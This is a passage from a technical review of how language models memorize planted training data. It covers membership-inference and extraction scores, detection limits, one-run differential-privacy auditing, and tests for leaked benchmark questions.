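Text planted 64 times can be identical each time or reworded. In the biographies that Wei and colleagues planted, rewording helped at high doses when a prompt gave only a person's name, but not when it gave every other detail. With the detailed prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies always picked the missing detail from a list, while the one trained on rewordings did so 89% of the time.

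Wei and colleagues also planted reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with no apparent effect. Their models with 1 and 8 billion parameters both scored at chance on the original questions, but this doesn't prove that they learned nothing. Even the clean 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28%, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can barely handle the multiple-choice format might have learned an answer without being able to choose its letter.

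The training objective can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. Most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Some also learn to fill in gaps, which is useful for editing code. Developers train this skill by removing a passage from the middle of a document and having the model predict it from the text on both sides. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens from the same sources, one with only next-token prediction and the other with gap-filling as well. For the second model, they rearranged half of the ordinary documents and all of the planted book excerpts for gap-filling. The two models did almost equally well on general benchmarks.

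They then gave both models 100 tokens of an excerpt and calculated the probability that each would produce the next 32. A stretch counted as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. The ordinary model had 3,279 extractable stretches and the gap-filling model had 2,230. Extraction from the ordinary model rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added a similar amount. Extraction from the gap-filling model rose roughly linearly, starting lower but ending higher at 128 copies.

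Because the curves cross, no constant factor converts one into the other. The crossing point also depends on the test, since longer stretches favoured the ordinary model. A likely reason is that the ordinary model was trained on each excerpt in the same order every time, while the gap-filling model was trained on copies cut in different places.

### Goldfish loss and the Apertus models

Developers can also change the loss function to make memorization less likely. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

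loss = −(1 / number of counted tokens) × Σ Gᵢ × log pᵢ

pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i, and Gᵢ is 0 for skipped tokens and 1 for the rest. Skipped tokens stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. A hash of the preceding tokens determines which ones to skip, so the same tokens are skipped in every identical copy of a passage. If they were chosen at random, a token skipped in one copy could count toward the loss in another.

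Suppose training skips 2% of tokens, or about ten in a passage of 500. If the model guesses each skipped token correctly with a probability of 0.7, it gets all ten right only about 3% of the time. After a wrong guess, its text may diverge from the passage.

Xu and colleagues compared models trained with and without Goldfish loss. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without it scored above 0.95 on Rouge-L for most passages. With Goldfish loss, the scores stayed below 0.4. These scores still tended to rise with model size and repetition, so the method weakened recall without always removing it. The Goldfish models did about as well as the others on general benchmarks.

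Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) then used Goldfish loss at a much larger scale in *Apertus*, training models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They set the loss to skip 2% of tokens, chosen by a hash of the previous 50, and planted Gutenberg passages up to 128 times each. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the first set appeared during the first 9 trillion tokens and a second set between 9 and 12 trillion.

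Neither model showed recall above the baseline on average, with prompts of 50 to 5,000 tokens. For the larger model, Rouge-L was 0.178 for passages it had never seen and 0.188 for those with 128 copies. These figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The output tended to repeat itself, which could have lowered the scores artificially, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues also had the model choose at random among likely tokens. This made the text about as varied as real prose, but Rouge-L still rose only from 0.175 for unseen passages to 0.180 for those with 128 copies.

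This is impressive for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't show how much Goldfish loss contributed. The passages were about 180 times more diluted than in Xu and colleagues' runs. The model then trained on another 3 trillion tokens without any planted passages, followed by about 225 billion more to teach it to handle long documents. Dilution and forgetting probably also lowered recall, since Goldfish loss alone had not brought every score down to the baseline in the smaller experiment. Separating these causes would require training a second Apertus with the ordinary loss.

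Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 still scored at least 0.7. All came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear many times on the web. The web copies often break lines in different places. One different token changes the hash, so the model can learn tokens from one version that it skips in another. The recorded dose for these passages was also wrong because it left out the web copies.

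Hernández-Cano and colleagues report one result that seems to conflict with Hubble's timing runs. Among the 5% of passages that the models recalled best, those from the earlier set scored higher, by 0.1 in some comparisons. They call this a possible primacy effect and warn that the two sets may differ in complexity. The warning is reasonable because the second set had only 167 passages at each dose, so its top 5% is about eight passages, and one or two famous poems could change the result.

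Hubble provides much better evidence on order, because Wei and colleagues planted the same texts at different times and changed nothing else. But they tested a small model with an ordinary loss, and the effect might differ at the scale of Apertus. A developer could test this by randomly assigning passages from one pool to an early or a late period of the same run.

### Weak recall and retained knowledge

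Low recall in a language model, like a low reading from blood plasma, may mean only that something is suppressing the signal.

Xu and colleagues changed how well their models recalled passages by moving text instead of changing the loss. Their ordinary models recalled a passage best when it came at the start of a training sequence and the prompt also started there. Skipping even the first 50 or 100 tokens reduced recall sharply. When they put 4,000 tokens of varying, unrelated text before each repeated passage, recall stayed near 0.18 even after 256 exposures.

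Yet the 8-billion-parameter model had learned a lot about these passages. Its average loss was about 4.4 per token on those it had seen once and only 1.3 on those it had seen 256 times. An audit based on loss would have found a strong response that an audit based on recall would have missed entirely.

Goldfish loss may hide knowledge in a similar way. It skips only 2% of tokens, so if it chose them independently, a ten-token secret would have an 82% chance of containing no skipped token. A fact that appears in several wordings is even harder to block, since the loss skips different tokens in each wording. The Goldfish models' good benchmark scores also suggest that they still learned facts from their training data. In Apertus, the share of distinct tokens in the greedy output rose from 0.23 for unseen passages to 0.31 for those with 128 copies. This may be a faint trace of the planted text,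 although Rouge-L barely changed.

The Apertus result supports a claim about copying long passages. To test whether the model learned the content of the passages, researchers should ask it and a paired clean model the same questions about that content.

### Interference between planted items

The rest of the training data for each planted item includes the other planted items. If planted biographies changed how well a model memorizes planted book passages, a curve measured with both in the corpus would not apply to a corpus with only one of them.

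Wei and colleagues tested whether the different groups of planted texts interfere with each other by training three models with 1 billion parameters, planting only the copyright texts in one, only the privacy texts in another and only the test questions in the third. Each model's results on the group planted in it closely matched those of the model with all the planted texts. This is good evidence that the three groups don't interfere much with each other on average, but the comparison can't detect interference within a group.

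ELLie tests whether models understand sentences with words left out, and many of its questions share the same first sentence. Wei and colleagues assigned these related questions to different doses without noticing. Models trained without the planted questions scored close to zero, while models trained with them scored above 50% even on questions with zero copies in the training data. The zero-copy questions could therefore no longer serve as controls, and Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study dilution. Assigning each family of related questions to a single dose would have avoided the problem.

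Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a method for finding such effects before an expensive run, called continual pretraining dependence testing. The researcher takes a saved version of a partly trained model, continues its training with the data from one experiment, and checks whether the outcome of another experiment changes. The results can be arranged in a matrix with entries

Dᵢⱼ = outcome j after training with the data of experiment i − outcome j after the same training without it

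The diagonal of D contains the effect of each experiment on its own outcome, which should be large. The other entries should be close to zero. For example, if row 3 is a poisoning experiment and column 5 is memorization of canaries, then D₃₅ is how much the poison changes the model's memorization of canaries.

Ten experiments give 90 off-diagonal entries. At a significance level of 5%, four or five of them would look significant by chance, so a researcher has to allow for the number of comparisons and look at the size of each effect.

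Bordt and Pawelczyk found negligible interactions between their ten experiments. Their test for interactions did detect previously reported dependencies between certain benchmarks, so it can find at least some. Their single run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, which would be unlikely if the experiments had strongly affected each other. A short test could still miss an interaction that builds up slowly over a full training run.

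### Checklist for reusing a curve

Before using a dose-response curve from one training run to judge another, a researcher should check the following:

1. **Items.** Are they the same kind of text, of similar length, and either exact copies in both runs or reworded in both?
2. **Test.** Does it use the same score, the same length of prompt and the same starting point in the text?
3. **Objective.** Do both runs use the same loss, with the same share of skipped tokens and gap-filling? If not, measure a new curve, because its shape may differ.
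4. **Model.** Are the size and the number of layers similar? A curve from a larger model will probably make the test look too sensitive for a smaller one.
5. **Corpus.** Are the total tokens, the batch size and the number of updates similar? A curve from a shorter run will probably make the test look too sensitive for a longer one.
6. **Timing.** Did the copies arrive at similar points, with similar learning rates and a similar amount of training afterwards, including fine-tuning?
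7. **Actual dose.** Has someone counted the copies left after filtering, and searched for near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus?
8. **Other planted items.** Has someone tested whether they interfere, and kept related items at the same dose?
9. **Direct check.** Does a small group of items planted in the new run fall on the old curve?

The last check is worth doing even if all the others pass. Suppose the old curve predicts a detection rate of 50% at 16 copies. If the curve still holds, chance variation would put the number detected out of 100 new items at roughly 40 to 60. If the test detects 30, the researcher should discard the curve. Detecting 48 would support using it for that kind of item near that dose. Ten new items would be too few, because almost any result would seem consistent with the curve.

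## Finding the detection limit of a memorization audit

Suppose an auditor has a trained model, planted items with recorded doses, and held-out items from the same pool. To find the lowest dose that a memorization test reliably detects, the auditor follows these steps:

1. **Score every item.** The auditor runs the test on all planted and held-out items and gets a number for each, such as the loss.
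2. **Set a threshold.** The held-out scores show what the test gives for text that the model never trained on. For a false positive rate of 1% with 3,000 held-out items, the auditor picks the score that only 30 of them pass. By chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.4%.
3. **Count detections.** At each dose, the auditor calculates the share of planted items that pass the threshold.
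4. **Read off the limit.** The auditor plots these shares against the logarithm of the dose and finds where the curve reaches a chosen detection rate, such as 95%.
5. **Estimate the uncertainty.** The auditor draws new sets of items at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and goes through steps 2 to 4 again. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the limits form a confidence interval. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.

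In an invented example, the test detects 2% of the items with one copy, 12% with 4, 58% with 16 and 97% with 64. If y₁ and y₂ are the results at two neighbouring doses d₁ and d₂, a straight line on the logarithmic scale gives

log d = log d₁ + (log d₂ − log d₁) × (target − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁)

The audit detects 50% of planted items at about 13 copies each and 95% at about 60. If an auditor reported 13 copies as the detection limit, the audit would still miss half the items repeated that many times. Currie found the same fault in the older rule for detection limits in chemistry.

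### Scores for single texts

The simplest score is the loss, −(1/T) × Σ log pₜ for a text of T tokens, where pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss and ranks texts in the same order.

A low loss may only mean that the text is easy. One correction subtracts the loss of a reference model that didn't train on the text. In fine-tuning, the model as it was beforehand can serve as the reference, and in pretraining a paired clean model can. Another correction needs no second model. It divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program:

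zlib ratio = loss / compressed size

A repetitive text has a low loss but also compresses to very little, so its ratio stays closer to that of other texts.

Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model found hardest. If E is the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, often with K = 20, the score is

Min-K% = (1 / size of E) × Σ log pₜ, for t in E

The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, such as a rare surname, while a text from the training data should contain fewer.

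Min-K%++ also takes account of how predictable each position was. It replaces log pₜ with

zₜ = (log pₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

and again averages over the lowest K%. Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, each weighted by its own probability. A token with a probability of 0.1 gets a high score where every alternative was less likely, and a low score where the model strongly favoured another token.

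Each threshold on exposure, the rank-based score for canaries, implies a false positive rate. A string the model never trained on exceeds an exposure of e with probability about 2⁻ᵉ, so a threshold of 6.6 gives a false positive rate of about 1%.

Verbatim extraction gives a yes or no. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a text and check whether its most probable continuation matches the next 50 exactly. Xiong and colleagues describe a version for attackers who can try repeatedly. If the model produces the right continuation with probability q on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

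1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1%, an attacker needs about 690 attempts for a 50% chance of success. A test based only on the most probable continuation would probably miss such a text.

### Worked limits for the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues compared several of these scores on the Hubble models. The table gives the AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The passages come from little-read books, and the test questions come from MMLU.

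| Material | Score | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages | Loss | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Book passages | zlib ratio | 0.530 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Book passages | Min-K%++ | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Biographies | Loss | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Biographies | zlib ratio | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
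| Biographies | Min-K%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| Test questions | Loss | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Test questions | zlib ratio | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.775 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Test questions | Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

Plain Min-K% never differed from the loss by more than 0.003, which is surprisingly close for a score designed to exclude most tokens.

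The detection limit here is the number of copies at which the AUC reaches 0.9. For test questions, the AUC of Min-K%++ rises from 0.731 at 4 copies to 0.943 at 16, and 0.9 is 80% of the way between those two values. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of copies gives a limit of 4 × 4^0.8, or about 12 copies. The same calculation gives the other limits, including those for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same 500 billion tokens.

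| Material | 8B, Min-K%++ | 8B, loss | 8B, zlib ratio | 1B, Min-K%++ | 1B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 12 | 24 | 35 | 76 | 148 |
| Biographies | 18 | 17 | 22 | 48 | 54 |
| Book passages | 32 | 39 | 39 | 116 | 154 |

The table shows that the detection limit, the number of copies a memorization audit needs, depends on the combination of test, material and model. Switching from loss to Min-K%++ halves the limit for test questions but leaves it unchanged for biographies. With Min-K%++, test questions are the easiest material to detect in the larger model, but biographies are the easiest in the smaller one. An auditor who changes the test, the material or the model therefore needs to measure a new limit.

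These limits are also rough. If there were about 500 biographies with 16 copies, chance alone would make their AUC uncertain by about ±0.02, so the limit of 18 copies could be anywhere from 15 to 22. The limit for passages is even less certain, because it falls midway between 16 and 64 copies and there are no measurements between those points to show the shape of the curve.

The clean model shows how large the chance differences are. Wei and colleagues ran the same tests on it, with the same groups of items, although it had trained on none of them. Its AUCs ranged from 0.450 to 0.545. Both extremes came from the 256-copy groups, which have the fewest items. With n planted and m held-out items and no real difference between them, the standard error of the AUC is about

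√((n + m + 1) / (12 × n × m))

This is 0.03 for 100 planted and 2,800 held-out items, which fits the spread in the clean model. It falls to 0.01 with 1,000 planted items.

Wei and colleagues call the results for a single copy nearly random, which is fair for finding individual texts. The results look stronger as evidence that one copy leaves a trace. Min-K%++ gives 0.580 for test questions in the planted model, against 0.510 for the same questions in the clean one. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 items planted once, so a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance.

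### What an AUC of 0.9 leaves out

The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of the texts the model wasn't trained on. An auditor who accuses a company of training on a book, or reports that a patient's record has leaked, needs a threshold with few false alarms. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate measures the fraction of planted items the test finds at such a threshold.

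If planted and held-out scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means lie μ standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(μ / √2)

true positive rate = Φ(μ − 2.33), at 1% false positives

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUC of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.81 and a true positive rate of only 30%. Under this assumption, an auditor who applied Min-K%++ to test questions with 12 copies would miss seven in ten. Currie's detection limit, with 5% errors of both kinds, requires μ = 3.29, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.99.

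This stricter criterion changes which score is best. For book passages, loss reaches 0.99 at about 62 copies. Min-K%++ reaches 0.987 at 64 copies but falls to 0.949 at 256, and it doesn't reach 0.99 at any dose tested. The drop surprised Wei and colleagues. Min-K%++'s division by σₜ may be the cause. If only two tokens are possible and the right one has a probability of 0.6, its score is 0.8. At a probability of 0.99, its score is only 0.1, although the model now predicts the text much better.

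Real scores often aren't normally distributed, and then two tests with the same AUC can find very different shares of the planted items at a low false positive rate. Suppose one test identifies 20% of planted items with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its AUC is 0.6, and it finds about 21% of the planted items at a 1% false positive rate. A test with normally distributed scores and the same AUC finds 2.5%. A privacy auditor should care much more about the first result, because a fifth of the records are completely exposed. The published Hubble tables contain only AUCs, but the models and items are public, so anyone can calculate the true positive rates.

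Auditors also need enough items to measure rare false alarms. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, a paper from Google on fine-tuning, uses 3,000 planted and 3,000 held-out canaries. It reports true positive rates at 1% and 10% false positives, and bootstraps the confidence interval of its main measure, an estimate of μ. It excludes thresholds with fewer than 30 canaries on either side, because noise dominates there.

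### Different tests, different verdicts

In Hubble, loss could detect Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in the training data, while verbatim extraction needed 16 copies. If a model trained on four copies of each article in a set, a court asking whether it can reproduce one of them would get a "no", while a publisher asking whether it trained on the set could get a "yes".

The best canaries also depend on the metric. In the Google experiments, which fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on emails from the energy company Enron, canaries generated at high temperature gave the strongest membership signal. For reconstruction, where the model had to complete the last ten tokens of a canary, moderate temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 worked best. Training on a strange text can noticeably raise the probability a model assigns to it without making the model able to reproduce it. The researchers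 subtracted reconstructions of held-out canaries from the count, so that endings the model could guess without having trained on them didn't count as leaks.

The attacker's prior knowledge matters just as much. Prompts that contained most of a Hubble biography extracted far more information than prompts with only a name.

Even this pattern has exceptions. The models easily reconstructed email addresses from every kind of prompt. They could write out a person's identification number when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but never when it contained only the name, because they continued with a generic sentence instead. When the prompt gave the name and nationality, the models picked the right occupation from a list less than half the time, while they nearly always got the other details right at high doses.

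An attacker who holds a stolen customer file can write much more detailed prompts, and so is much more likely to extract memorized data, than a stranger who knows only a name. An audit should therefore state what its prompts contained, and preferably include detailed ones.

A score can even fall as memorization increases. As the Hubble models memorized a planted chat more strongly, they assigned a lower probability to its speaker's personal description, which the chat never stated. An auditor who looked only at that probability would have concluded that more training on the chats made the speakers safer, but the models could match some descriptions to usernames.

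### Stronger attacks

A detection limit can fall when someone invents a better test, so it describes the test more than the model. The best-established improvements compare the target model with other models trained for that purpose. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), the leading attack, LiRA, needs 32 to 256 such models, while a later attack, RMIA, needs one to four but more queries. Training 32 copies of Hubble's larger model on 100 billion tokens each would take about 244,000 GPU hours, more than the whole Hubble project used. An auditor with a paired clean model already has one reference model, so RMIA is a natural choice.

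Other attacks use more of the model's internal workings. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention, the internal weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. On the Pythia models, it reports nearly perfect separation for scientific papers and mathematics problems, and weaker results for GitHub code and a technology forum. This would be a large improvement, since Duan and colleagues found no AUC above 0.6 on Pythia outside GitHub. Before relying on the attack, an auditor should run it on randomly planted items and on a clean model. If it also separates the groups in the clean model, it is detecting some difference between them other than whether the model was trained on them.

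The Google paper strengthens audits when a company releases only text written by a fine-tuned model. The auditor generates 100,000 emails with the model, trains a second model on them, and tests that second model for the canaries. Even a canary that never appears in the emails may slightly change their wording, and the second model accumulates these small changes. This method detected far more canaries than counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in the emails, although access to the fine-tuned model itself gave a much stronger signal still.

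### Completing text that was never in the data

Verbatim extraction can raise false alarms, even though a model seems unlikely to reproduce 25 tokens by accident. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model without 1,000 memorized sequences, and it still completed 74.4% of them.

Bordt and Pawelczyk deliberately picked sequences that an earlier model had already completed, many of them boilerplate such as software licences, so the 74.4% isn't the false positive rate of extraction in general. A false positive rate measured on one kind of material shouldn't be assumed to hold for another. An auditor who finds no false alarms among held-out biographies still doesn't know how common they are among licences.

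A model can sometimes complete a text it was never trained on, so an audit should also try the same prompts on a model that lacks the text. Borkar and colleagues, who study fine-tuning, discard every sequence that the base model could complete before fine-tuning. In pretraining, the comparison can be a paired model trained without the planted text.

False alarms also add up when auditors search large collections. Suppose an auditor scans a million documents, of which 1,000 were in the training data, with a test that finds 30% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The test correctly flags 300 documents and wrongly flags about 10,000, so only about 3% of the flagged documents were in the training data. Such a test can still show that a collection as a whole leaked if it flags significantly more than 1% of the documents, but it can't support a claim that any single document did.

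### Privacy auditing in one training run

Planted items can also test a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much a single record can influence the result of training. A training method satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

P(result in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, second dataset) + δ

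A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Developers usually get this guarantee by limiting each training example's influence on every weight update and adding random noise.

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower one. If δ is negligible, any membership test implies

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

once the auditor has allowed for statistical error in both rates. A test that finds 30% of records at 1% false positives therefore implies an ε of at least ln 30, or 3.4. If a developer has proved that ε is at most 2, then the proof or the code contains a mistake.

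The obvious way to estimate these rates is to train hundreds of models with and without one record, which is hopeless for a language model. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) use many canaries in one model instead:

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each. Heads goes into the training data and tails stays out.
2. The developer trains the model once.
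3. The auditor scores all the canaries, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstains on the doubtful ones in between.
4. The auditor compares the guesses with the coin flips.

With δ = 0, differential privacy caps the chance of a correct guess at e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues prove that r guesses are no more likely to reach any given number correct than r independent guesses that each have that chance of being correct. The proof relies on an independent coin flip deciding whether each canary is included. Without it, the auditor would have to assume that canaries in the same model behave like separate experiments.

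Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are right. The best estimate of ε is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2, and the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6. With 900 correct guesses out of 1,000, that bound rises to 2.0. Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier whose ε was proven to be at most 4. With access to the model throughout training, they obtained a lower bound of 1.8. The canaries reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points.

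The differential privacy guarantee applies to single records, so each canary should appear only once. If a canary appears 16 times, the audit tests the protection of a group of 16 records, and an ε of 1 for a single record guarantees only an ε of 16 for that group.

The true ε may lie anywhere between the two bounds, and the gap doesn't close just because the auditor adds canaries. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) explain why, using three deliberately terrible algorithms that have no privacy guarantee at all:

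- One publishes a single record chosen at random. The auditor can guess that record and has no information about the thousands of others, so the overall success rate is close to 50%.
- One publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. In a single run the auditor will probably see nothing, and the expected success rate is only 1/2 + p/2.
- One publishes whether the number of ones in a list of zeros and ones is odd or even. Someone who knew every entry but one could work out the last, but the auditor doesn't know the others and can only guess.

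Keinan and colleagues prove that these gaps are the only ones. For the standard private training method, they consider the last gap, interference between canaries, the most important. Each canary adds its own effect to the same weights, which hides the effects of the others. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, therefore optimize canaries to be easy to detect while disturbing one another as little as possible. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) instead improves the statistics. It proves that the canary scores approach a normal distribution and uses this result in place of simple right-or-wrong guesses.

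Optimizing the canaries can more than double the lower bound an audit finds. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) audited image models trained with an ε of 8 and found a lower bound of 0.148 with random canaries and 0.392 with optimized ones. The higher bound is still about a twentieth of the guarantee. A developer who presented it as the model's actual privacy level would be badly misusing the audit. The Google paper makes the same point about audits in general, that low measured leakage is necessary for privacy but often not sufficient.

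### Wording a negative result

Suppose the auditor prompts a model with the openings of n planted passages and it completes none. The true share p of such passages that the prompt would extract could still be above zero. The chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 passages, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share is at most 1%. The passages must be independent draws, so 300 passages from three books would justify much less confidence.

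An upper bound of 1% on the memorization rate can still allow for many memorized texts. When Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million stretches of web text, it memorized about 0.015% of them, or 150. An auditor who tested 1,000 random stretches would most likely have found none and reported an upper bound of 0.3%, which allows for 3,000. Borkar and colleagues used only features of the base model to predict which texts it would memorize, and in a fresh sample, the 1% ranked riskiest contained about 95% of the memorized texts. An auditor who wants to find rare leaks should therefore plant more high-risk items.

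The 3/n rule suits extraction tests, where false alarms on random material are rare. When a test instead compares each item's score with a threshold, some items will pass by chance. If 5 of 400 planted items pass at a 1% false positive rate, chance alone would account for about 4. The 95% upper bound on the share that passes is 2.6%, so training on the items raised that share by at most about 1.6 percentage points, if the false positive rate is accurate.

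A good report of a negative result states the material, dose, model, test and bound, and shows that the test works at a higher dose. The developers of Apertus did much of this by stating their prompt lengths and the number of copies at which recall stayed near the baseline. An auditor of a hypothetical model might write: "We planted 300 biographies four times each. Given the first 50 tokens, the model completed none of them, so this prompt extracts at most 1% of such biographies. The same test extracted 90% of the biographies planted 64 times. The loss still separated the four-copy biographies from held-out ones, with an AUC of 0.65, so the model retains some trace of them."

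## Correcting benchmark scores for leaked test questions

Suppose a model scores 72% on a benchmark, and auditors then find some of the questions in its training data. The leak may have added 20 points to the score, or nothing if the model would have answered those questions correctly anyway. Detecting a leak and correcting the score are therefore separate tasks, and researchers have used planted questions for both.

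### The ordering test

Each membership score in a memorization audit covers one text. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) instead uses the order of the questions in a whole test set. Benchmarks usually circulate as files with a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should not give it a higher probability than a shuffled order. Training on the file may raise the probability of the original order, because the model may learn which question follows which.

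The simplest version of the test compares the published order with m random shuffles. If k of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If a model never trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to have any rank, so p falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. But with 100 shuffles, p can't fall below about 0.01. A model may also assign some orders a higher probability for reasons unrelated to training on the file, for example because similar questions are next to each other.

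Oren and colleagues therefore recommend a second version:

1. The auditor divides the file into blocks of neighbouring questions, for example 50 blocks of 20.
2. For each block, the auditor computes the log-probability of the published order and subtracts the average log-probability of about 50 shuffles. The result is sᵢ.
3. The auditor checks whether the average of sᵢ is above zero, using t = average / (standard deviation / √number of blocks).

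If the average difference is 2 and the standard deviation is 5, 50 blocks give t = 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.003. The published order now only needs to score higher than the average shuffle, and p has no fixed lower limit.

To measure the sensitivity of this test, Oren and colleagues took ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions, and shuffled each one so that the order of its questions was arbitrary. They planted the shuffled sets in a corpus of 20 billion tokens and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on it. The test missed all three sets that were planted once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. It detected all seven sets that were planted 10 or more times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. When they repeated the experiment with one to seven copies, the test detected some sets at two copies, and they put the detection threshold at about four.

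They also tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of leaks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. Among roughly 30 tests, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so they treat it as borderline. They infer from the planted sets that these models probably didn't see most of the test sets more than two to ten times. I would not rely on that range for Llama 2, which trained on about 100 times as much text as the model with the planted sets. In that much text, a test set could have to appear more often to be detected.

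The test also works only if the questions leaked together and in order. If they were scattered across many web pages, the test cannot detect the leak, even if the model has memorized every answer.

### Score inflation at known doses

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted individual questions at random places in the training data to measure how much they raise a score. They mixed seven multiple-choice benchmarks, held out 10,000 questions, and planted others between 4 and 144 times. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, an amount called Chinchilla-optimal after the model whose developers recommended it.

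| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions in the pretraining data added 6 points to the smallest model's score and about 16 to the scores of the two largest. At 144 copies, the score barely reflected ability, since the smallest model scored slightly higher than the largest despite scoring 10 points lower on held-out questions.

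Most developers now train on far more than the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, which reduces the effect of leaked questions. In the smallest model, 12 copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 points after training on twice the optimal amount, but had no detectable effect after 15 times the optimal amount. When Bordt and colleagues planted all the copies early in another run and then trained on fresh text, even questions with 144 copies eventually lost their advantage. Some of the advantage remained when the model instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens. The researchers also added four copies of each question from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

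Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine that shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. The direct contribution of an early update to the final weights is multiplied by

Π (1 − learning rate × weight decay)

over all the later updates. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a tenth of the contribution is left after about 77,000 updates. In the experiments, models forgot leaked questions even faster than this. A developer can calculate the product for a run that would be too expensive to repeat, although early data may also influence a model indirectly, by changing the direction of later updates.

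Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated the main experiment in their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four copies of each test question raised its score by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. The 1.6-billion-parameter model in the table gained about 16 and 43 points from the same numbers of copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model had trained on seven times as many tokens per parameter. A developer who knows only that each question leaked four times can't find the right correction in either paper.

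The training objective also affects how much leaked questions raise benchmark scores. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, leaked 50 questions per benchmark and kept the exposure fixed, but gradually changed the loss to reward confident predictions more. Accuracy on the leaked questions rose, by about 20 points on average for their largest model, while accuracy on the other questions hardly changed.

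Leaked questions can also raise a model's scores on questions that did not leak. Bordt and colleagues found that all the benchmarks they examined contain near-duplicates, or questions whose text reveals the answer to another, and filtered these out before planting. When Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points.

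### Leaks that lower the score

A leak can lower the score when the test uses a different format from the leaked questions. When WinoGrande questions were planted in the Hubble models' training data as multiple choice and tested as completed sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

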